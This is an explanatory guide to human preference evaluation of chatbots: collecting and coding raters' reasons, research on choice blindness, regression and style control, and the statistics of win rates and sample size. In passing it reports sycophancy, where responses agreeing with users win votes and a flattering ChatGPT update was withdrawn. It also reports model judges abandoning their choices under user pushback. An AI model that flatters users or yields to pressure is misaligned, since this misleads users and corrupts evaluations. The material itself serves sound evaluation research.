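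Writing reasons takes longer than copying text. For each pair, the 2025 NVIDIA instructions required a justification of the choice and a separate explanation of each response's helpfulness score, in 50 to 250 words. Together these come to 110 to 550 words per pair, or roughly 3 to 14 minutes of typing at 40 words a minute. The form in the invented example asks for only a sentence or two. At the same speed, 1,000 answers of 20 words each would take about eight hours to type, and most developers could afford to pay for that time.

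The effect of fatigue is harder to estimate. The presentation study collected 18,000 explanations, with three raters for each of 2,000 pairs and three explanations from each rater per pair. If the five professionals shared the work equally, each wrote 3,600. Xi and colleagues do not report whether the explanations became worse over time. A developer can check for this by comparing the length and variety of each rater's early and late explanations.

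Tired or bored raters may also write formulaic answers. In the 2024 NVIDIA data, only about 47% of the sentences that named the better response contained the word "because". The rest mostly stated a preference without giving a reason in the same sentence, although a reason sometimes came later. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier work in which requiring open-ended comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. In their own pilot studies, workers tended to give very short excerpts until the instructions specified a length.

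Raters may also repeat the instructions in their reasons. NVIDIA told its code raters to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. Words about length or detail appeared in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general tasks, and Wang and colleagues thought the instructions were probably the cause. If a form lists accuracy as its first criterion, some raters will mention accuracy for that reason alone.

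One way to limit these drawbacks is to ask for a tag on every vote and a written reason on a random third of them. The software should select which votes need a written reason, and tell the rater only after they have voted. If raters could choose when to write, they would probably write mainly when a response had annoyed them.

### From free text to a table of reasons

The developer in the example has 880 written reasons for votes that were not ties. It can turn them into a table as follows:

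1. **Hide the systems.** The developer replaces "left" and "right" with "the chosen response" and "the other response". The people who classify the reasons, called coders, should not know which system won.
2. **Write a codebook.** Someone reads about 100 reasons drawn at random from wins and losses, groups similar ones and defines each group. For example: "Correctness: the rater says that a response states something false, or that the other gets it right. A missing fact counts as completeness."
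3. **Decide how many codes each reason can have.** If coders pick only the main reason, the counts will add up to the number of votes. If they record everything mentioned, the percentages can add up to more than 100.
4. **Double-code a sample.** Two people separately code the same 200 reasons.
5. **Measure agreement and revise.** The coders discuss their disagreements, clarify the definitions and test them on a new sample, because they will remember the reasons they have just discussed.
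6. **Code the rest and count.** The developer then restores the names of the systems and counts each code separately for wins and losses.

Suppose the coders use six codes: correctness, organisation, completeness, length, instructions and other. They agree on 168 of the 200 reasons, or 84%. Given how often they use each code, they would agree on about 20% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.80. Overall kappa can be high even when one code is poorly defined. If most of the 32 disagreements are between correctness and completeness, the counts for those two codes are not yet reliable.

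The boiler rater's "I could send this as it is" does not clearly fit any of the named codes, so it would go under "other". The developer should read every reason in that group. If many raters say something similar, "ready to use" needs its own code.

Counting keywords is faster than coding by hand, but it can go badly wrong. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the 2024 justifications contained words associated with each quality, such as "accurate" or "wrong" for correctness. They also had a language model decide whether each justification discussed that quality. The 2025 paper then published new keyword counts for the same dataset, using the same lists of words:

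| Quality | Keywords, 2024 paper | Keywords, 2025 paper | Language model, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% |

The 2024 counts used one justification per pair, while the 2025 counts seem to cover all of them. This can hardly explain a fivefold difference for correctness, since the texts were about equally long. The 2025 paper does not comment on the difference. The language model's figures are not a reliable standard either, because the model only marked whether a justification discussed a quality. A rater who writes "both are accurate, but the first is clearer" has discussed accuracy, although clarity decided the vote. A developer can use a language model as a coder, but should give it the full codebook and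 check its codes against the double-coded sample.

### What the reasons reveal about the candidate

With one main reason per vote, the example produces this table:

| Why the candidate won | Votes | Share | Why the candidate lost | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better organised | 210 | 44% | Factual error | 180 | 45% |
| More complete | 150 | 31% | Too long | 120 | 30% |
| More correct | 70 | 15% | Ignored instructions | 60 | 15% |
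| Other | 50 | 10% | Other | 40 | 10% |
| Total | 480 | 100% | Total | 400 | 100% |

Raters gave correctness as the deciding reason for 250 votes, and the candidate lost those 180 to 70. It won the other 630 decided votes 410 to 220, or 65%. Its overall lead of 80 votes therefore hides a serious weakness in correctness, which the developer could not have found from the totals. The developer still has to decide how this should affect the release.

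This finding depends on the codebook. NVIDIA's rating forms combine correctness and completeness into one quality, and its keyword list for correctness includes "complete" and "missing". If the developer did the same, it would add the candidate's 150 wins for completeness to its 70 for correctness. The candidate would then appear to win on the combined quality by 220 to 180, and the table would no longer show the problem with factual errors.

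The developer should next check the 180 reported errors, since some raters will have been wrong. Highlighted passages would make this much faster. The developer can then group the confirmed errors by subject. If many involve legal deadlines, for example, it can test the candidate on more questions about deadlines. It should also check a random sample of the responses that won, because a rater who praised a response's organisation may have missed an error in it.

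The developer should be more careful about acting on the 120 complaints about length. The candidate also won 150 votes for being more complete, and both results may come from its longer responses. Longer responses contain more claims, so length may also explain some of the factual errors. Before changing the candidate to produce shorter responses, the developer should compare shortened responses with the originals on a new set of prompts, to see whether shortening loses the votes for completeness along with the complaints.

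## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

In the invented example, raters blamed 180 of the candidate's 400 losses on factual errors and 120 on length. These figures come from what raters wrote after voting, and people are not always right about why they chose something. A rater who complains about length may have chosen the other response because it was on the left or had a neater list. Psychologists have tested how well people explain their own choices since the 1970s, and the later results are less discouraging than the well-known early ones. Developers can also look for reasons in the votes, by working out which features of a response predict that raters will choose it.

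### Explanations that miss the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly all denied it had mattered.

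In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at a later answer. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or they liked the box. Some of these explanations may have been true, since about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it without the hint.

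People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what did. On this account, people report a cause correctly if it is both noticeable and plausible.

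The researchers had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The stockings were also an unusual test because any reason based on quality had to be false, whereas two chatbot responses nearly always differ in some way that could justify a choice. Still, position is the kind of cause that raters will fail to report. In the invented example, moving the candidate to the left raised its share of decided votes by 9 points, but a codebook built from raters' reasons would probably have no category for position.

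### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows an error across a group, but not which shoppers were mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual errors. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

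Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Detection was no more than 26% even by the most generous count, which included an interview afterwards. Judges who did not know which reasons followed a swap found those reasons just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons given for real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

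The researchers called this effect choice blindness, and it occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled. The participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

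In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the same kind of test on people comparing chatbot responses. Each of 50 online participants judged 20 pairs from a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. After ten of the choices, the software showed one response alone, told the participant they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

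One participant chose a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The software then displayed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The participants' preferences may have been weak to begin with. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also had to justify a response without seeing the alternative, so many may have just described what was good about the text in front of them. A developer can make this mistake less likely by keeping both responses on the screen and marking the one the rater chose.

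### People who notice but say nothing

A participant who does not object to a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs on a computer, and swapped the chosen photograph for the other one in 8 of 30 trials. Participants had five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice, and they reported 56% of the swaps at once. When the researchers later explained the swaps and asked which pairs had been affected, participants picked out more than 80% of those they had not reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised.

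Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Wu's participants may have reasoned similarly, since nine of them did not object to any swap but later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

Choice blindness may therefore be partly a reluctance to speak up, in which case people know their own preferences better than the effect suggests. Of the ten participants who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. A rater can know what she preferred and still write a convincing defence of the alternative, so the confidence and detail of a reason are poor evidence to a developer that it influenced the vote.

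Model judges have a similar weakness. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses and explain why, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the first answer contained no explanation, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Having their earlier reasoning in the conversation apparently helped the models correct the false statement. When Wu instead argued that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. A developer should therefore collect a model judge's choice and explanation together, without a follow-up message that hints at an answer.

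### When people can report what moved them

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent reply to Nisbett and Wilson. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights calculated from their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. Decision scientists who tried to predict the correlation for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

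Participants might have scored well just by knowing what people usually want in a home. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants apparently knew something about their decisions that observers could not work out from the choices.

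Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured explained the variation. The task also made accurate reports easier, because it listed the nine attributes and, in the study of homes, the instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose. A chatbot response comes with no list of attributes, and such a list would not include the response's position on the screen.

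These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's rule about noticeable and plausible causes better than their general pessimism about stated reasons. "It gave the wrong deadline" describes a specific error that a rater would notice and a developer can check. "It felt more trustworthy" is harder to check, and the rater may not know what produced the feeling.

### When explaining a preference changes it

Asking for a reason can also change the preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while others wrote about an unrelated subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with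 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler found a similar pattern when 243 students chose college courses. They suggested that people who analyse their reasons focus on the wrong criteria and then base their choices on those criteria.

The MIT Press Reader points out that most of the jam tasters tried all five jams before giving reasons for any of their opinions, so they may have forgotten how the early ones tasted. In a first version of the study, students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more with the experts, but only five people took part. Expert opinion is also a doubtful standard, since a student who likes a different jam has not made a mistake.

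Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this last point and measured satisfaction instead. They let 43 students take home either a Monet or Van Gogh print or a humorous poster. Of the students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, 64% took an art print, compared with 95% of those who did not. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

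This is a small study of posters, but release tests are also meant to predict what people will be happy with after weeks of use. The result strengthens the earlier case for having raters vote before they give reasons, especially if they are judging tone or style. The risk may be smaller with expert raters. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier work in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot.

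### Inferring reasons from votes

An inferred reason does not depend on what raters write. The developer measures features of both responses in each pair, such as their length and number of bullet points, and calculates how well the differences predict the votes. The usual method is logistic regression:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁·(difference in length) + b₂·(difference in formatting) + …

P is the chance that the candidate wins a decided vote, so the left side is the log-odds of choosing it. Each difference is the candidate's value minus the current system's. The weights b₁, b₂ and so on measure how strongly each feature predicts the choice. The constant b₀ is the candidate's advantage when the two responses have the same length, formatting and other measured features. Developers can add the position term described earlier in the same way.

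Analysts usually take the natural logarithm of length, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000. With a weight of 0.6, doubling a response's length adds 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42 to its log-odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 60%.

In the invented example, the raw log-odds are ln(480/400), or 0.18. Suppose the candidate's responses average 0.34 higher in log length, or about 40% longer, and the fitted weight on log length is 0.6. At the average pair, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.34 = 0.20. Subtracting this leaves −0.02, or a 49.5% share of decided votes, so the candidate no longer leads. This is approximate because the log-odds of a pooled result are not exactly the log-odds at the average pair. In practice, the developer would take b₀ directly from the fitted regression.

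### Why the lengths have to vary

The regression can only separate length from other advantages if the difference in length varies between pairs. Suppose the candidate's response were exactly 40% longer every time. All of these explanations would then fit the votes equally well:

| Constant b₀ | Weight on length b₁ | Predicted log-odds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | The candidate is better and length has no effect |
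| −0.02 | 0.6 | 0.18 | The candidate wins only because raters like length |
| 0.52 | −1.0 | 0.18 | The candidate is much better but raters dislike its length |

To tell whether raters prefer the candidate for the reasons they give or for its length, the developer needs pairs in which the candidate's response is about as long as the other one, or shorter. If the candidate wins these pairs at least as often as the pairs in which its response is much longer, length probably doesn't explain its lead.

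Even when length varies a lot, the regression does not prove that length caused the votes. The candidate may write more when a question needs a fuller answer, and win those comparisons because its response is more complete. In the regression, those wins would count as an effect of length. Adding a measure of completeness would help, but someone first has to judge how complete each response is.

The adjustment therefore misleads if the extra length was useful. In the example, raters gave completeness as the reason for 150 of the candidate's wins. If a tenant asks what her landlord must do and only the candidate explains it, the explanation makes the response longer, and the adjustment would take away credit for answering the question. But if the extra words repeat the question and add a cheerful summary, the adjustment removes an advantage gained from text that users may come to find annoying.

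The raw result estimates how raters respond to the candidate as it is. The adjusted result estimates how they would respond if the measured features, such as length, had no effect on their choice. Users will receive the candidate as it is, so the adjusted result should not simply replace the raw one. A large gap between the two is a reason to read the longer responses to see what the extra words contain.

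### Which features raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used regression to estimate how much different kinds of error lowered the overall scores people gave to model outputs. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. The researchers also prompted models to write more or less assertively, and found that crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive text. A rater may therefore reward a confident tone while believing she is rewarding accuracy.

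Raters also seldom mention whether a response agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which response people chose. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too flattering.

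The public voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced a similar regression, called style control, in 2024. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula used to rank models. Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The researchers warned that longer responses might also tend to have better content, which the adjustment could not rule out.

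Researchers using these methods must decide in advance which features to measure. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, has a language model propose principles that might explain a set of votes, such as "choose the more concise response". It then keeps those that best reproduce the votes. The same group's *Feedback Forensics* (2025) has a model judge which response in each pair shows more of a given trait, then compares those judgments with people's choices. Both depend on a model recognising the trait correctly, so a developer should check a sample by hand.

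Movva, Milli and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), instead trained a neural network to find recurring differences between responses and then described them in words. In seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what could be predicted about people's choices. The favoured features depended on who was voting. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while raters in two other datasets disliked them. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, even when the alternative was toxic. A developer should therefore estimate how much each feature matters from its own raters' choices instead of using estimates from a public site.

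An evaluation should estimate how features such as length influence raters from their votes rather than from a reward model's scores. In a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons, Wu found a correlation of 0.16 between a response's length and its score. When Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in half of the training pairs, which removed the information about people's preferences, the correlation was still 0.15. At least some of the correlation between length and a reward model's scores may therefore have nothing to do with raters.

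### When the two kinds of reason disagree

Suppose a fact-checker examines the 70 wins in the example that raters credited to correctness and finds that the candidate was more accurate in 30 of them. In most of the others, both responses were equally accurate but the candidate sounded more certain. The regression gives confident tone a positive weight, although hardly any rater mentioned it. The stated reasons are still useful because they show that raters wanted accuracy, even though the regression shows that they mistook a confident tone for it. A developer that looked only at the regression might make the candidate sound even more certain, which would make its errors harder for users to spot.

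The results for length also seem to conflict. Raters blamed length for 120 of the candidate's losses, yet the weight on length is positive. Both results can be right if most raters like a somewhat longer response and some dislike a very long one, because a single weight averages over the whole range. The developer can check this by grouping the pairs by relative length. If the candidate wins 60% of decided votes when its response is up to 50% longer than the other, but only 42% when it is more than twice as long, the complaints are about the longest responses, and shortening every response would be a mistake.

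If a feature predicts votes but never appears in the stated reasons, raters may not notice it or may not want to admit that it influences them. It may also be correlated with something that affects votes but that the developer did not measure. If raters often give a reason that has no matching statistical effect, they may be repeating a word from the instructions, or the developer may have measured the quality badly, for instance by counting bullet points to judge how well organised a response is.

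An experiment can settle some of these cases. To test formatting, the developer could copy 300 of the candidate's responses, remove the heading and bold formatting from the copies without changing the words, and have raters compare the two versions blind. If the formatted version wins 60% of the votes, excluding ties, formatting affects the choice, whatever reasons raters give. To isolate length, the developer should cut only repetition and padding when making the shortened responses suggested earlier, and someone should confirm that no useful information was lost.

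## From votes to a result: win rates, uncertainty and sample size

The candidate in the invented example won 480 comparisons, lost 400 and tied 120. A different 1,000 prompts, or different raters, would have produced slightly different totals. Before drawing conclusions from the 80-vote lead, the developer has to convert the votes into a win rate and estimate how much that rate could vary by chance.

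### Two ways to count ties

The developer can count each tie as half a win or leave ties out:

Win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / all votes = (480 + 60) / 1,000 = 54%

Share of decided votes = wins / (wins + losses) = 480 / 880 = 54.5%

The two figures are close because ties are rare here. If instead 800 of the 1,000 votes were ties and the candidate won 110 of the other 200, it would have 55% of the decided votes but a win rate of only 51%. The first figure covers only the votes in which raters saw a difference, and doesn't show how rare those votes were. A developer that reports either figure should also report the number of ties.

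### The standard error and the interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and publishing a standard error with every score. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one sample to the next. If a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, it is:

SE = √[(w + t/4 − p²) / n] = √[(0.48 + 0.03 − 0.54²) / 1,000] = 0.0148

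Here w and t are the shares of wins and ties, p is the win rate and n is the number of votes. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the win rate, so it runs from 51.1% to 56.9%. The true win rate is the one the developer would get from unlimited prompts and raters of the same kind. If the developer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true win rate.

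The more familiar formula, √[p(1 − p)/n], applies only when every score is 0 or 1. With ties in the data, it gives a standard error of 1.58 points, which is slightly too large. Miller found the same error in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. The formula is correct for the 880 decided votes, where it gives an interval of 51.3% to 57.8%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a refinement that is more reliable when a win rate is near 0% or 100%. In the example, it gives almost the same range (51.2% to 57.8%), but the difference can be larger in small tests. If a candidate wins 19 of 20 votes, the simple interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

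All of these intervals account only for chance error. If one side's responses were missing the user's location, more votes would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### The sign test

The sign test measures how surprising the result would be if neither system were better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, credits it to a 1946 paper by Dixon and Mood. It ignores ties and treats each decided vote as a fair coin toss. With 880 decided votes, the expected number of wins is 440 and the standard deviation is √880 / 2 = 14.8. The candidate's 480 wins are 40 more than expected, or 2.7 standard deviations. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 0.8% of the time.

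This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so the candidate's lead is significant. The p-value isn't the probability that the two systems are equally good, and it doesn't measure how much better the candidate is. With 100,000 decided votes, a share of 50.4% would also be significant, although few users would notice the difference.

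### How many votes a test needs

A test's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decided votes a comparison needs:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

δ is the distance of the candidate's true share from 50%. The term z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

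| True share of decided votes | Decided votes for 80% power | Decided votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes. The 880 decided votes in the example were enough to detect a true share of 55%, but would have given only about a 22% chance of detecting a true share of 52%. The candidate needed at least 470 wins, or 53.4%, to reach significance, so if its true share were 52%, any significant result in its favor would overstate that share by more than a percentage point.

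The developer also has to allow for ties. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) and found that 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. At a 44% tie rate, the developer would need about 1,400 votes to get 780 decided ones.

Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 decided votes. In one of his examples, the candidate wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full test of about 730 votes. But the standard error of a share based on 50 votes is 7 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 50%, meaning there is no difference to detect, or 62%, meaning fewer than 200 votes would be enough. It is safer for the developer to decide on the smallest improvement worth releasing and collect enough votes to detect it.

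### Several votes on one prompt

The formulas so far assume that votes are independent. Three votes on the same two boiler emails are not, because if one email is plainly better, all three raters will probably choose it. The second and third votes then add little information about how the systems compare on other prompts. The design effect measures the loss:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of votes per prompt and r is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. With three votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so 1,500 votes on 500 prompts provide as much information as 750 independent votes. The developer would get more information from fewer votes by collecting one vote on each of 1,000 prompts. Even an unlimited number of votes on the original 500 prompts would provide no more information than 1,000 independent votes.

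The 9,622 questions in DROP, a reading test, concern only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no such increase for Arena votes, but Arena's users hardly ever submit the same prompt, so his result doesn't show that a developer who collects three votes on each prompt can ignore the grouping.

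A developer that wants several votes per prompt can generate a fresh pair of responses for each vote. Wang found that randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from the answers. If the same held for votes, the correlation between votes on fresh pairs would be at most about 0.2, and the design effect for three votes would be at most about 1.4 instead of 2. But the developer could not use those votes to measure agreement between raters, since no two raters would have seen the same responses.

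Votes by the same rater are correlated too, because someone who likes long answers will apply that taste to every pair. Suppose ten raters each judged 100 of the pairs in the example, and the correlation between one rater's votes was only 0.02. The design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.02, or almost 3. The 95% interval would then run from 49% to 59%, and the candidate's lead would no longer be significant. Having 100 raters cast ten votes each would reduce the design effect to 1.18.

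Errors of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. In the example, the true standard error would then be 2.5 to 3.7 points instead of 1.5.

A simple remedy for repeated prompts is to average the votes on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the averages. To account for differences between raters as well, the developer can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prompts and whole raters at random from the data, recalculates the win rate each time, and measures how much the results vary. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used a multi-level bootstrap and found that p-values rose once it included differences between raters. It also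 found that adding ratings per item can be an efficient way to reach significance, especially with measures that use the whole distribution of ratings. For an average win rate, it is usually better to spend the budget on more prompts.

### Better, or not much worse

A superiority test checks whether the candidate is better than the current system. The candidate in the example passes because the whole 95% interval is above 50%. But some candidates are not meant to be better. If a new version costs half as much to run, the developer may be content to show that users won't find it noticeably worse.

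To show that a candidate model is not meaningfully worse than the current one, a developer needs a non-inferiority test. Finding no significant difference in a superiority test is not enough, because a very small test would nearly always produce that result. A non-inferiority test uses a margin, which is the largest loss of quality the developer would accept. Under the usual rule, set out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the developer fixes the margin before seeing the data, and the candidate passes if the 95% interval excludes any loss as large as the margin.

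Suppose the developer accepts a margin of 3 points, so the lower end of the interval has to be above 47%. With 12% ties, a win rate of 47% means that the candidate wins 41 comparisons in every 100 and loses 47. A cheaper candidate wins 430 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 440 and ties 130:

| Test | Win rate | 95% interval | Better? | Not worse by 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original candidate, 1,000 prompts | 54.0% | 51.1% to 56.9% | Yes | Yes |
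| Cheaper candidate, 1,000 prompts | 49.5% | 46.6% to 52.4% | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cheaper candidate, 2,000 prompts, same shares | 49.5% | 47.5% to 51.5% | Not shown | Yes |

The results from the first 1,000 prompts are inconclusive. If two systems are truly equal and 12% of votes are ties, the developer needs about 1,900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with this margin.

The margin should come from something outside the test. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared compressed coding models with less compressed ones and allowed a loss of up to 3 points, partly because moving up to a larger model gained at least 5.2 points. After correction for testing four model sizes, the p-value was below 0.1% for the models with 3 billion parameters, but 5.1% for those with 1.5 billion and 7 billion, just above the usual threshold. The study's verdicts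 were the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. Because that range is narrow, a developer who set the margin after seeing the results could often change the verdict.

Medical researchers use wider margins when the alternative has clear benefits. In the CAP-IT trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, described in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), the margin for lower doses and shorter courses was 8 points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, well within the margin. An 8-point margin would be hard to defend for a chatbot if the only benefit were slightly lower costs for the developer.

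### Looking early and looking in many places

A developer that checks the votes as they arrive, and stops as soon as the candidate is significantly ahead, is more likely to get a false result, because each check is another occasion on which a significant difference could occur by chance. If the systems are equal and the developer tests at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals through the votes, the probability that at least one test shows a significant difference is about 14%.

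The simplest solution is to test once, after a number of votes chosen in advance. If the developer wants to test five times, it can require a p-value below about 1.6% each time, which brings the overall chance of a false result back to 5%. The final result in the example had a p-value of 0.8%, so it would still pass.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a method that lets the developer check the result after every vote. It works like a bet against the claim that the systems are equal. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a tenth of the current stake on the candidate at each vote. A win multiplies the stake by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many votes the developer collects.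 In the example, 480 wins and 400 losses would bring the stake to 1.1⁴⁸⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 37, so the developer could conclude that the candidate is better. Betting half the stake each time would leave practically nothing after the same 880 votes, because the candidate's advantage is too small to support such large bets.

Subgroups create a similar problem. If the developer splits its prompts into 20 categories and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false result is 64%. The intervals will also be wide, about 13 points each way for a category of 50 prompts.

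In the earlier breakdown of the example, the candidate had a win rate of 60% on 600 writing tasks and 45% on 400 coding tasks. With 12% ties in both groups, the coding result has a p-value of about 3%. This is reasonable evidence of a weakness if the developer had planned to test only those two groups. If coding was the worst of ten categories and the developer noticed it only after seeing the results, the evidence is weak and new coding votes should be collected. The evidence that the two win rates differ is much stronger, because the gap is 15 points with a standard error of 3 points.

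### Choosing the best of several candidates

Developers often test several candidates and release the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high because chance probably helped the candidate win, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose ten candidates are all exactly as good as the current system, and the developer tests each on its own 1,000 prompts, as in the example. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.48 points, the highest score will therefore be about 52.3% on average. The chance that at least one of the ten will appear significantly better than the current system is 22%.

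Real candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest:

Expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, κ is the expected maximum (1.54 for ten candidates), and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the ten candidates differ in true quality as much as chance makes their scores differ, h² is 0.5 and σ is 2.1 points. The best will score 3.2 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will be luck.

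Hu and Tang tested models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a fixed set of tasks. After many rounds with the same 16 tasks, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These were automatic scores rather than human votes, but a developer that chooses every release with the same 1,000 prompts will similarly tend to keep versions that happen to suit those prompts.

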